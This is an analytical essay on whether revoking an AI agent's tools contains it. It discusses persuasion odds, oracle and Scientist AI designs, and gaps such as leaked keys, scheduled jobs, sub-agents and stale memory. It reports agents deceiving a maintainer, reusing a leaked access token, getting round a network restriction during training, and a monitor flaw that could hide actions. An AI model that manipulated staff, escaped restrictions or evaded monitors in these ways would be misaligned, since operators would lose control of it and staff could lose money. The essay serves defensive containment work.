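A persuader that usually fails may still succeed if it gets enough chances. Let *p* be the probability that the agent manipulates its reader in any one conversation, and suppose the conversations are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. All *n* conversations then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

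1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, the probability that every conversation fails is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. An office that has forty conversations a day with the agent reaches a thousand in 25 working days.

| Chance per conversation | 100 conversations | 1,000 conversations | 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
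| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *np*, the average number of successes. The 63% figure is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that *p* is 0.001, which is an illustration and not a measurement of any model.

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, imagine an extreme case in which a message from space contains an AI, and people run it on an isolated computer on the moon. The AI might offer a cure for cancer in return for a 10% increase in its computing capacity, and once people accept, there is no clear point at which to stop trading. Hippke and Learned conclude that if the AI has a non-zero chance of escape in each period, it will eventually get out.

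A nonzero chance of escape each month doesn't make escape certain if the chance shrinks fast enough. Suppose the operators learn from each month's attempts and halve the chance of escape every month, starting from 0.1%. The monthly chance never reaches zero, but the chance that the agent ever escapes stays below 0.2%, because 0.1% + 0.05% + 0.025% and so on never exceeds that. Escape becomes certain only if the monthly chances add up without limit, for example because they stay above some fixed level.

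Independence is also a poor assumption for a single model that talks to the same few people. Suppose that 1 model in 100 manipulates its reader in a tenth of its conversations and the other 99 never do. The average chance per conversation is still 0.1%. Over 1,000 conversations, a manipulative model is almost certain to succeed at least once, but the company has only a 1% chance of having deployed one. The overall chance is therefore about 1%, compared with 63% if the conversations were independent. For the same average, at least one success is less likely when conversations tend to succeed or fail together. If they all succeeded or all failed together, the chance would stay at 0.1% however many there were.

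That helps a company that is still choosing a model, but not one that has already chosen a manipulative one. A company may not know whether it has, because a manipulative model could behave well for its first thousand conversations.

The odds of manipulation can also rise over time if the agent remembers which arguments failed or the clerk grows more trusting or tired, and fall if the staff warn one another. A staff member who notices an attempt can end the series by having the model shut down, so noticing failed attempts reliably can matter as much as resisting them. Suppose each conversation has a 0.1% chance of successful manipulation and a 1% chance that someone catches an attempt and stops the system. Even with no limit on the number of conversations, the chance that manipulation ever succeeds is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%.

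In prompt-injection tests of Claude Opus 4.7, attackers had a reported success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt and 5 to 6% over 100 attempts. If attempts were independent, the rate over 100 attempts would have been about 10%. The lower rate suggests that the attackers' failures were concentrated among attacks the model could reliably resist, although rounding in the 0.1% figure could account for the gap. These attacks targeted a model, and the pattern may differ for people.

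### Ability and motive

The number *p* combines the chance that a system tries to manipulate its readers with the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Critics of the argument can ask for evidence of both in the model in question.

*Superintelligence 8* reports an objection to Bostrom from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as a person does to a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant and a mouse. A commenter on Tuxedage's post notes that an adult is far more intelligent than a two-year-old, yet may be unable to persuade a hostile one to eat vegetables. Stubbornness does protect people, but the finance staff can't resist everything the agent tells them if they want to use its answers.

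Whether an agent would try to regain its tools is a separate question, as IEET's summary of Bostrom also notes. An agent that made odd payments because it matched an invoice to the wrong order may have no motive to do so. But the motive needn't be hostile. The Mythos 5 agent in the AISI incident deceived a maintainer to try to complete a challenge that AISI had set. An agent told to finish the month-end run might likewise press for its payment tool. Other people can also supply a motive, through a dishonest employee's request or instructions hidden in an old invoice.

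The argument shows that revocation still relies on the people who read the agent's text to enforce some of the company's limits. The harness will block a payment every time, whereas the clerk will refuse only if the clerk sees a reason to. Harm can also occur without manipulation, as when the Meta engineer followed an agent's bad advice. But without evidence of ability and motive, the argument doesn't show that the purchasing agent will probably escape.

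The company can change which powers those readers hold, for example by requiring two people to approve the return of the payment tool. If the agent had a 0.001 chance of persuading each of them, independently, its chance of persuading both would be one in a million, or about 0.1% over a thousand attempts. But the second person may approve the request because the first one did, in which case the second approval adds little protection. It would help if the second person judged the request from the payment log and had never talked to the agent.

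A remaining risk alone is not a reason to stop reading. Hippke and Learned think nobody can be certain of making a complex message from space safe, but they strongly encourage people to read one because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. *The AGI Containment Problem* recommends more caution with AI. It concludes that past some level of intelligence, people shouldn't hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system, and that at a higher level still, they should handle even its log files with great care. For the purchasing agent, a ban on conversation would mean closing the chat window and doing without its answers.

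## The view that revocation works only if the text is restricted too

The company could instead keep the chat window open and limit what the agent can send through it. On this view, revoking the purchasing agent's tools is worth doing but isn't enough, because the agent can still write anything to people who can pay invoices. People who plan incident response at AI companies treat revocation as one of several measures to combine. AI safety theorists consider a system that never had tools and ask how narrow its answers must be for people to read them safely.

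### Revocation among other measures

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists 20 measures a developer can take when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The measures fall into five kinds, and a developer can combine them to suit the threat. Limiting tool use is only one of the 20. The five kinds would affect the purchasing agent's text as follows.

| Kind of restriction | Examples from the framework | Effect on the agent's text |
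|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block certain users, or admit only approved ones | Fewer people read it |
| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts or users | The agent writes less |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs; reset sessions; let the model only answer queries | A filter stops some answers, and resets stop the agent building on earlier conversations |
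| Use case restrictions | Prohibit high-stakes uses; limit tools | Tool limits leave the text alone, but a ban on payment advice would cover some of it |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or delete it | The agent writes nothing new |

Some of these measures would reduce the risk of manipulation without anyone having to judge what a passage means. The company could restrict the chat to people who can't approve payments or restore tools. It could also cap the number of conversations. At the illustrative 0.1% chance of manipulation per conversation, cutting forty independent conversations a day to ten would lower the chance of at least one successful manipulation in 25 working days from 63% to about 22%. The cap would help less if the staff responded by having longer conversations.

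Filters are more fragile. In one of the framework's fictional cases, a company relies on filters to keep its model from giving out dangerous information. Attackers use a leaked model from another developer to find ways around the filters faster than the company can fix them. The company then withdraws its model from everyone, including trusted customers, because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts.

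O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutdown can itself do harm by breaking customers' applications, which in some industries could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, so few customers had come to depend on either. A developer whose model runs inside thousands of businesses would find the decision harder. The framework also depends on the developer controlling access to the model. Once outsiders have their own copy, the developer can't enforce most of these restrictions.

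The same reluctance to shut systems down shapes MI9, the design from Barclays. Wang and colleagues give it four levels of containment:

1. Closer monitoring lets the agent keep working while the software records more of what it does and people check its high-risk decisions.
2. Planning intervention lets the agent finish its current task, but it can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed them.
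3. Tool restriction revokes some kinds of tools and supplies safer or read-only versions where it can.
4. Execution isolation moves the agent to a controlled environment with simulated tool results.

Stopping a trading agent partway through its work can leave the bank with unhedged positions, which are trades with nothing to offset their risk. Stopping an agent that monitors risk could disrupt the supervision of a whole trading desk. The problem is milder for the purchasing agent, but if it is stopped after paying an invoice and before recording the payment, someone could pay the invoice again.

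None of the four levels limits what the agent says to people. The first two add human checks, but the people doing them may rely on the agent's own account of its plans. MI9 looks for bad sequences of events, such as a bank transfer that no manager approves within 60 seconds. If the agent persuades the manager to approve the transfer, the sequence satisfies the rule.

The tests of MI9 can't show how much this gap matters, because no real manager had to decide whether to believe an agent. One version of Google's Gemini model wrote the 1,033 synthetic scenarios and graded the results, and another version produced the logs. In these tests, MI9 blocked 58% of attempted violations, far more than the 12% and 2% blocked by two combinations of existing monitoring tools.

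### Oracles

Without tools, the purchasing agent is roughly an oracle, an AI system confined to answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control oracles in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. It could bribe or blackmail its users, pretend to be benevolent, or give answers that look harmless but change the world in ways that eventually lead to its release.

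Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to design an oracle that would be safe even if it were extremely persuasive. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one answer it could give would get it released. They therefore don't need to know how often a persuader would succeed, a question the AI-box games left open. They also assume that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. Their first design removes the reward for a manipulative answer, and their second prevents the oracle from sending one.

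### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle answers each question as if nobody would ever read the answer. If the finance staff ask it for the price of steel in three months, it predicts what the price would be if nobody read the prediction.

1. They put the question to the oracle, which produces a number.
2. A random process decides whether to erase the answer, which it does only rarely.
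3. If it doesn't erase the answer, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do the staff see the number.
4. If it does erase the answer, the staff never see it. An automatic system waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle according to how close the number was.

The oracle doesn't know in advance whether its answer will be erased before anyone reads it. If people read the answer, the oracle's reward is zero whatever it writes, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. It can earn a reward only when the answer is erased, and then only by being accurate.

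In symbols, let *F* be the future price and *o* the oracle's answer. Let *I* be 1 if the answer is erased and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose average is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. One such rule is *S* = −(*F* − *o*)². Suppose that when the answer is erased, *F* has mean *m* and variance *v*. The average score is then −*v* − (*m* − *o*)². Nobody has read the answer, so *o* can't affect *m* or *v*, and the oracle does best by answering *m*.

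Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the company made a fixed profit. When a prediction was published, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70% of the fixed amount plus 60% of the prediction. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, a published prediction of 6 led to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones.

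That remaining error results from making the oracle safe. An oracle rewarded for being right after publication would predict 10.5 for the same company, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The prediction would be accurate, but only because the oracle had made it. This kind of reward therefore encourages predictions that bring themselves about.

For warnings, the counterfactual answer is more useful anyway. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. If the staff ask which supplier will fail to deliver, they want to know what will happen if they do nothing. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so users wouldn't lose any real answers.

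In the original design, the oracle learns only from erased answers, so it learns slowly if erasures are rare. If the system erased one answer in 100, the oracle would need 100,000 questions to get feedback on 1,000 answers. At forty questions a day, that would take the finance office 2,500 working days, or about ten years. The questions must also have answers that an automatic system can check. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment whenever the answer is erased. The staff can't put an erased question to a second oracle instead, because the first might predict this and base its answer on a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

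The design also depends on the oracle having this reward as its only goal. The company can't give the purchasing agent that goal after an incident, because revoking its tools doesn't change the model. Hiding some of its answers at random would therefore inconvenience the clerk without helping to contain the agent.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe in advance.

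1. The operators write the list, leaving out anything that might lead to the oracle's release.
2. They ask a question, and the system lets the oracle send only an answer from the list.
3. They act on the answer and see what happens.
4. They reward the oracle for that one answer, and the episode ends before the next question.

In one example, the oracle predicts which stock on a list will do best over the next week. If the list has *n* stocks and the chosen one finishes in place *r*, the reward is (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), so the oracle gets 1 for choosing the best stock and 0 for choosing the worst. An answer that would free the oracle might be worth far more to it, but that answer isn't on the list.

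A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among *n* answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A choice from a list of 8 suppliers carries at most 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. A 500-word page of prose has about 3,000 characters, including spaces. English is quite predictable, so a common rough estimate is one bit per character.

| What the system can send | Number of possible messages | Bits |
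|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 8 suppliers | 8 | 3 |
| One of 1,024 order numbers | 1,024 | 10 |
| A page of prose | about 2³⁰⁰⁰ | about 3,000 |

The number of possible pages has more than 900 digits. A person can think through the consequences of eight answers in an afternoon, but nobody could do this for every possible page. A filter therefore has to check each page after the model has written it.

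Limiting an answer to a few bits doesn't make it harmless. If the purchasing agent can only answer "pay" or "don't pay", it sends one bit per invoice, and a clerk who follows its advice can still lose €48,000. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design is meant to ensure that no answer frees the oracle. The company would also have to consider what its staff will do when they receive each answer.

Short answers can also convey a lot of information in total. Forty answers a day at 3 bits each come to 3,000 bits in 25 working days, as much as the page of prose. The oracle must therefore optimize only for the reward for its next answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over many answers that each look safe.

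Two oracles could do the same together. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each oracle's 32 possible messages are safe on their own, but one of the 1,024 combinations may be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this only if the operators can check the first half and reward the oracle for it before they ask for the second.

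Some questions are unsuitable even with a safe list. People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so it can make a stock rise just by naming it. The best questions have the same right answer whether or not the oracle speaks. Questions with no obvious measure of success need one devised for them. If the oracle picks a research project, for example, funders could support both that project and one chosen at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did.

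The company could limit the purchasing agent to a list of answers today, which it couldn't do with the counterfactual reward. The harness would discard any output not on the list, just as it blocks payment calls, whatever the model was trying to do. The harness can't make the model indifferent to later questions, but starting a fresh conversation for each question would make it harder for the model to build a message across several answers.

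The staff would lose most of what they kept the agent for. The agent could tell them which of eight invoices doesn't match its order, but it couldn't explain the mismatch, draft a letter to the supplier or mention a ninth invoice that nobody had asked about. Someone would also have to think of the possible answers before asking, which is most of the work for many questions.

Short answers are also easy to compare. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests running several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. Honest oracles would often pick the same supplier from a list of eight, but they would almost never write identical pages of text.

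### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances, which are the actions open to it. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control, and they propose building a system with no goals.

Revoking an agent's tools reduces only its affordances, the ways it can affect the world, and doesn't remove all of them. Bengio and colleagues note that even a system sealed inside a computer keeps some, because it can interact with its operators. Their proposed design, Scientist AI, therefore limits the output to probability estimates and also tries to keep goals from forming during training.

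1. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well.
2. A user supplies a question together with a possible answer.
3. An inference machine, which is a neural network, estimates the probability that the answer is true, taking all the plausible theories into account.

Suppose the head of finance wants to know whether a duplicate database entry caused the odd payments. The purchasing agent can give her a convincing story and ask for its payment tool back. A Scientist AI would give her a probability that it did, say 15%. It would treat the agent's explanation as evidence that the agent had written it, not that it was true.

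Several features are meant to keep the system from having goals. It retains nothing from one query to the next, and its training never rewards it for what happens in the world. The preference for simple theories also counts against hidden instructions, because each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial weight, so ten extra bits divide that weight by 1,024. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, as with the counterfactual oracle.

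A probability rounded to the nearest percent has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits. But a bare number is of limited use to someone deciding whether to restore a payment tool, and the design lets people ask for explanations and question each step. Those explanations are prose, which can carry far more information. Readers then have to trust that the training worked, because the answers are no longer limited to a short list.

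Bengio and colleagues' system is designed to have no goals, but they also worry about people misusing it, for example to design weapons or write propaganda. They therefore propose filtering its text by having a second copy of the system estimate the harm an answer might do and withhold the answer if the risk is too high.

Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit, to build the system. In January 2026 he said he was now very convinced that AI without hidden goals was possible, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). In July the group released a paper with a mathematical argument for the design's safety. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its central idea as "consequence invariance", meaning the system has no incentive to influence what happens as a result of its predictions. To do serious harm,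 it would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training would push it towards that. Separate code that people can audit would handle any tool use.

The argument shows that a dangerous system is very unlikely if certain conditions hold, so its value depends on whether a real training run can meet them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the methods behind their proposal only for short theories in particular fields. LawZero planned to demonstrate its approach on open-source models before seeking the money to train at the scale of the leading systems, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, argues that the method would fall short in practice and in theory, and that success would lead to the same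 alignment failures as with agents. One of its objections is that an AI may not be able to predict the world well without being able to model itself. This is a fair concern because the system's answers would change the world it is predicting.

The finance staff could use Scientist AI to replace the purchasing agent or to monitor it. Revoking the agent's tools wouldn't turn it into a Scientist AI, because any goals it has came from its training. To monitor the agent, Scientist AI would have to be at least as capable, so LawZero would need to keep pace with the leading developers.

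### Tool AI and agent AI

Even if someone builds a safe system that only answers questions, its owners may not leave it that way. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could take the form of a tool. His example was Google Maps, which shows the user a route but leaves the driving to them. A "tool AI" would recommend actions and let a person decide whether to take them.

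The writer Gwern Branwen replied in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such systems would tend to lose out to agents. An agent is worth more to its owner because it doesn't wait for a person to carry out each recommendation. It can also become more capable by choosing which data to gather and which calculations to run. The pressure to build agents comes mainly from owners and competitors, so it would exist even if the tool had no desires, despite the essay's title.

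A system that only answers questions can easily be turned into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues concede about their own design, Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, have a program carry out the answer, and include the result in the next question. The purchasing agent works similarly. Revoking the agent's tools breaks this loop, but anyone who controls the harness can restore it.

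Gwern's economic point has held up in the market so far. According to Infobae, Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still pursuing autonomous agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs. The claim that agents must also be more capable is less certain. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system without goals could still propose the experiments most likely to decide between competing theories, for people to run. If that works, a tool could have much of an agent's advantage in gathering data, though it would have to wait for people to run the experiments.

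Karnofsky's proposal can still be right for a particular office, because a company can decide to accept a slower system. But the finance staff would feel the pressure Gwern describes by the end of the first month. A clerk now spends several minutes checking each payment the agent recommends and entering it by hand, and restoring the payment tool would save all of that time. The staff would want the tool back even if the agent wrote nothing persuasive.

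## Whether revocation really removes the tools

Before the finance staff argue about giving the payment tool back, somebody should check that it is gone. What an agent can still do after revocation depends on how the operators removed its tools and what it set up while it had them, though people on every side of the dispute tend to assume it can only write.

### Instruction, hiding and refusal

The operators can tell the purchasing agent not to use the payment tool, hide the tool from it, or have the harness refuse the call. These options can have different results if the model writes a payment call anyway.

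| Method | Does the model see the tool? | What happens if it writes the call |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Yes, along with a rule against using it | The harness makes the payment |
| Hiding | No | The harness may still make the payment, if the payment code remains connected |
| Refusal | Yes, unless the operators also hide it | The harness blocks the payment |

A model can easily write a call to a tool it no longer sees. The purchasing agent has made hundreds of payments, and its conversation still contains those calls, including the tool's name and input format. An invoice with hidden instructions could also supply the name. Operators who hide the tool therefore also need the harness to refuse calls to it.

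### A test of the three methods

Lee and Lee's case for enforcing rules in software draws partly on an experiment by Uppala (2026), an independent researcher. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala tested a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and the servers that supply its tools. The proxy works with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call tools.

1. The operators label each tool by its purpose, such as payments or analytics, and give each agent a signed token that states its role.
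2. When the agent's software asks which tools exist, the proxy returns only those that fit the role.
3. When the agent makes a call, the proxy checks the role again before passing the call on. This blocks calls to a tool whose name the model invented or read in a hidden instruction.

The proxy therefore both hides forbidden tools and refuses calls to them. To compare it with instructions, Uppala wrote 200 tasks that would tempt an agent to use a tool outside its role. Some named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some claimed the authority to override the rules, and some began with an innocent request and led up to the forbidden one. The registry held 507 tools, and without the proxy each model was shown between 71 and 182 of them at a time. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

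| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

In the body of Uppala's paper, the range from 48.5% to 68.5% comes from a condition with no guidance at all. With instructions, the range was 4.0% to 37.0%. Lee and Lee, however, cite the higher range as the result of "prompt-only control", and Uppala writes in the abstract that the models chose forbidden tools at about that rate despite explicit instructions. Telling a model which tools it may use in fact helped a great deal with two of the three models and only a little with Qwen. Uppala found no way to predict this difference from a model's general capability.

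For a finance office, the most worrying tasks are those in which a user claims authority. In one, a user tells an analytics agent "I'm the CFO" and orders an urgent $5,000 refund. With no guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool in 96% of such tasks. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced this to 22%, the model's worst result with that list on any of the four kinds of task.

The rates probably overstate how often these models would go wrong in ordinary use, because Uppala required the model to call some tool every time. A further test let the models decline, and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Haiku made no call 99% of the time with the list in its prompt, and did no better with the proxy. Qwen made no call 35% of the time with the list and 86% with the proxy. Llama and Qwen are small models by the standards of 2026, so the exact percentages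 are weak evidence about the systems a company would now use as agents.

The experiment could hardly have produced any figure other than 0%, because a model couldn't choose a tool that the proxy had left out. This is an advantage for containment, since the result doesn't depend on which model the company runs. But Uppala's proxy gives no protection if someone steals the key that signs the tokens or tampers with the tool registry, or if the agent hands its work to another agent with wider permissions.

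The list of tools can also change after the operators have checked it. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), the software that runs an agent gets its list of tools from the server that supplies them, and typically shows the model all of them, including any that the server adds later. Suppose the company blocks its bank's payment tool by name, and the bank's next update adds a tool for scheduling transfers. The block wouldn't cover the new tool, but software that allowed only a few named tools would refuse it.

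The harness also has to check permissions often enough. Lee and Lee note that revoking a data-sharing agreement ends an agent's authority only if the software checks for revocation at each decision. If the purchasing agent's harness reads its permissions only when a session starts, an agent that started work at nine could keep making payments after the operators revoked the tool at noon.

### Permissions that linger

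Agents often keep access for a whole job when they need it for only one step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this in coding agents. In the paper's main example, an agent has to carry a new setting from one file into another. At first it can use only the first file and its tests. When it needs the second file, it asks for access, and a supervising program called Portico grants it through a temporary handle. Once the tests pass, Portico removes the handle from the agent's options and rejects any later attempt to use it.

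Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. The two did equally well on the tasks. Portico rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its purpose had ended, while the other system allowed all ten. In a scripted check of six outdated attempts to write to files, Portico blocked every attempt and the other system allowed them all.

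These results also follow largely from how Santos-Grueiro built the two systems. They confirm that the check works and that withdrawing access didn't harm the agents' work in these tests, but they don't show how often an agent in normal operation would try to use a permission it should no longer have.

A smaller comparison bears on whether refusing forbidden actions is enough without also hiding them from the agent. Santos-Grueiro showed the agent a wider range of options while Portico enforced the same policy as before. No forbidden action went through in either case, but blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84. The sample was only four episodes, so the size of the increase means little. Hiding the options spared the system some fruitless requests, but operators might want to see those requests. If the purchasing agent keeps trying to pay an unknown supplier after losing the tool, its attempts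 are a clue to what caused the odd payments.

Revocation can come too late to stop a call already under way. If the harness approves a payment and the operators revoke the tool a second later, the money may still leave the account. Portico's guarantee assumes that it handles one request at a time. When several are in progress, a system has to check the permission again immediately before acting, or revocation will stop only new approvals.

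An agent can also use a remaining tool in place of a revoked one. Santos-Grueiro points out that a shell, which lets an agent type commands to a computer, can access many resources and have many kinds of effects. If the purchasing agent had a shell, taking away its email tool might not stop it from sending email. Removing every tool avoids this problem.

### Keys, scheduled jobs and sub-agents

A harness that refuses every tool call still controls only the calls that pass through it. The payment tool works because the bank accepts a credential, such as a password, key or token, as proof that the caller may move money. In a well-designed system the tool's code holds the key and the model never sees it. But people leave keys in databases, files and emails, and the purchasing agent has read all three. The bank will still accept a copied key from anyone who presents it, even after the company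 revokes the agent's tools.

An agent with no tools can't use the key, but it can write it out for someone who can. It may also have left a copy somewhere while it had its tools. In AISI's July tests, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left where anyone could find it. To prevent this kind of reuse, the company has to ask the bank to cancel the key and issue a new one. Keys that expire after an hour would limit the damage even if nobody remembered to cancel them. In its overhaul after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reduced what it calls standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force even when nobody is using them.

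Scheduled jobs are simpler but easy to forget. If the payment tool accepts future dates, the agent could have entered a transfer for next Friday, and the bank will carry it out without further action from the model. An agent with access to a server could have set a script to run every night. Revoking the tool prevents new jobs but doesn't cancel existing ones. The operators have to check the payment log, the bank's list of pending transfers and any server the agent could reach, and cancel any jobs they find. They can ask the agent for a list, but they shouldn't assume it is complete.

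Sub-agents pose a different problem because they can have tools of their own. If the purchasing agent had handed routine questions from suppliers to a second agent with its own email account, the second agent could keep writing to suppliers after the harness began refusing the first agent's calls. Whether revocation also stops the second agent depends on how permissions pass from one agent to the next. Lee and Lee describe an industry proposal for data sharing in which a second agent inherits the scope of the first one's credential. If the second agent's permission depends on the first's, and the software checks that link at every call, one revocation can end both. If the second agent received its own copy, the operators have to find it and revoke it separately.

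Sub-agents that the revoked agent delegated to may be hard to find. Lee and Lee observe that an agent can delegate to agents that the data's owner has never heard of. They designed a limit on how much authority an agent can pass on, but they haven't tested it. Revoking the sub-agents' tools too, as Barclays' MI9 does, requires a record of what each agent delegated and to which agent. A company without such a record may have to cancel every credential the first agent could have shared and see what stops working.

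### Old rules in an agent's memory

The memory that some agents keep between sessions can contain rules the company has since withdrawn. When a newer fact contradicts an old one, many memory systems mark the old fact as invalid but keep it, so that people can later check what the agent had on record at the time. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether the mark has any effect when an agent looks something up.

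They tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. In each of nine scenarios, they gave the system an old record that permitted something harmful and a newer one that forbade it. One old policy, for example, let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000. They then asked the system an ordinary question and passed whatever it returned to a language model, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They tested nine models, with ten trials for each scenario.

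None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy had lapsed. Another recorded it but didn't report it to the program querying the system. The only two systems that returned both the old record and its replacement ranked the old record higher in every scenario, and the models then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Five of the scenarios included an explicit instruction against the unsafe action.

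In these trials, the models received the text of the two records without the dates or validity marks, so they had no indication of which policy was current. One of the two systems, mem0, returned the old record only when the researchers changed its default setting. The result is a reason for a company to test its own configuration, not to assume that its agent will act on old rules 40% of the time.

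An old record in the purchasing agent's memory can't restore its payment tool, as long as the harness takes permissions from the company's settings instead. But the record can still affect what the agent writes. If the company used to let one person approve invoices under €50,000 and now requires two, the agent may tell the clerk that one signature is enough. The record could also cause problems months later, after the operators have fixed the original fault and restored the tool.

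Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks records when the agent reads them. It holds back any record it can identify as revoked or in conflict with a replacement, but it can't do this if the memory system hides the revocation mark and the old record doesn't plainly disagree with its replacement. Deleting the old record would be more reliable, but the history would be lost.

### OpenAI's pauses of July and September 2026

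OpenAI has twice withdrawn tools on a much larger scale than a single finance office. The July pause, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face, applied to inference, which means running a model to produce output.

OpenAI's account gives no single end date for this pause because workloads resumed one at a time. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, under stricter rules for a forthcoming model named Astra. OpenAI had also restricted Astra's network and tool access in work that continued, so it was using partial revocation alongside the pauses.

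OpenAI separately paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI later wrote that this pause did not stop all research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Its only figure is for the new monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one workload or service would not by itself give access to the internet. That is a useful standard for revocation in general, because it assumes that some control will fail.

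On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round a network restriction. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe enough to carry out, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Rediff, an Indian news site. In August, OpenAI had said that staff handling its most serious alerts should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real violation within 30 minutes. It is unclear whether this alert was in that class, but the delay shows that operators need to rehearse revocation as well as plan it.

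OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Before resuming, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and do further red-teaming (attacking their own system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised what the agent did. It called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones.

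The red-teaming was worth the delay. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI says it found no route that an agent could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. After repairs, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. That count seems to start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. OpenAI decided on the wider pause after that date but by 27 September, when IANS reported it, so the wider pause lasted between four and 11 days.

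Outside reviewers have not fully confirmed OpenAI's repairs. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported.

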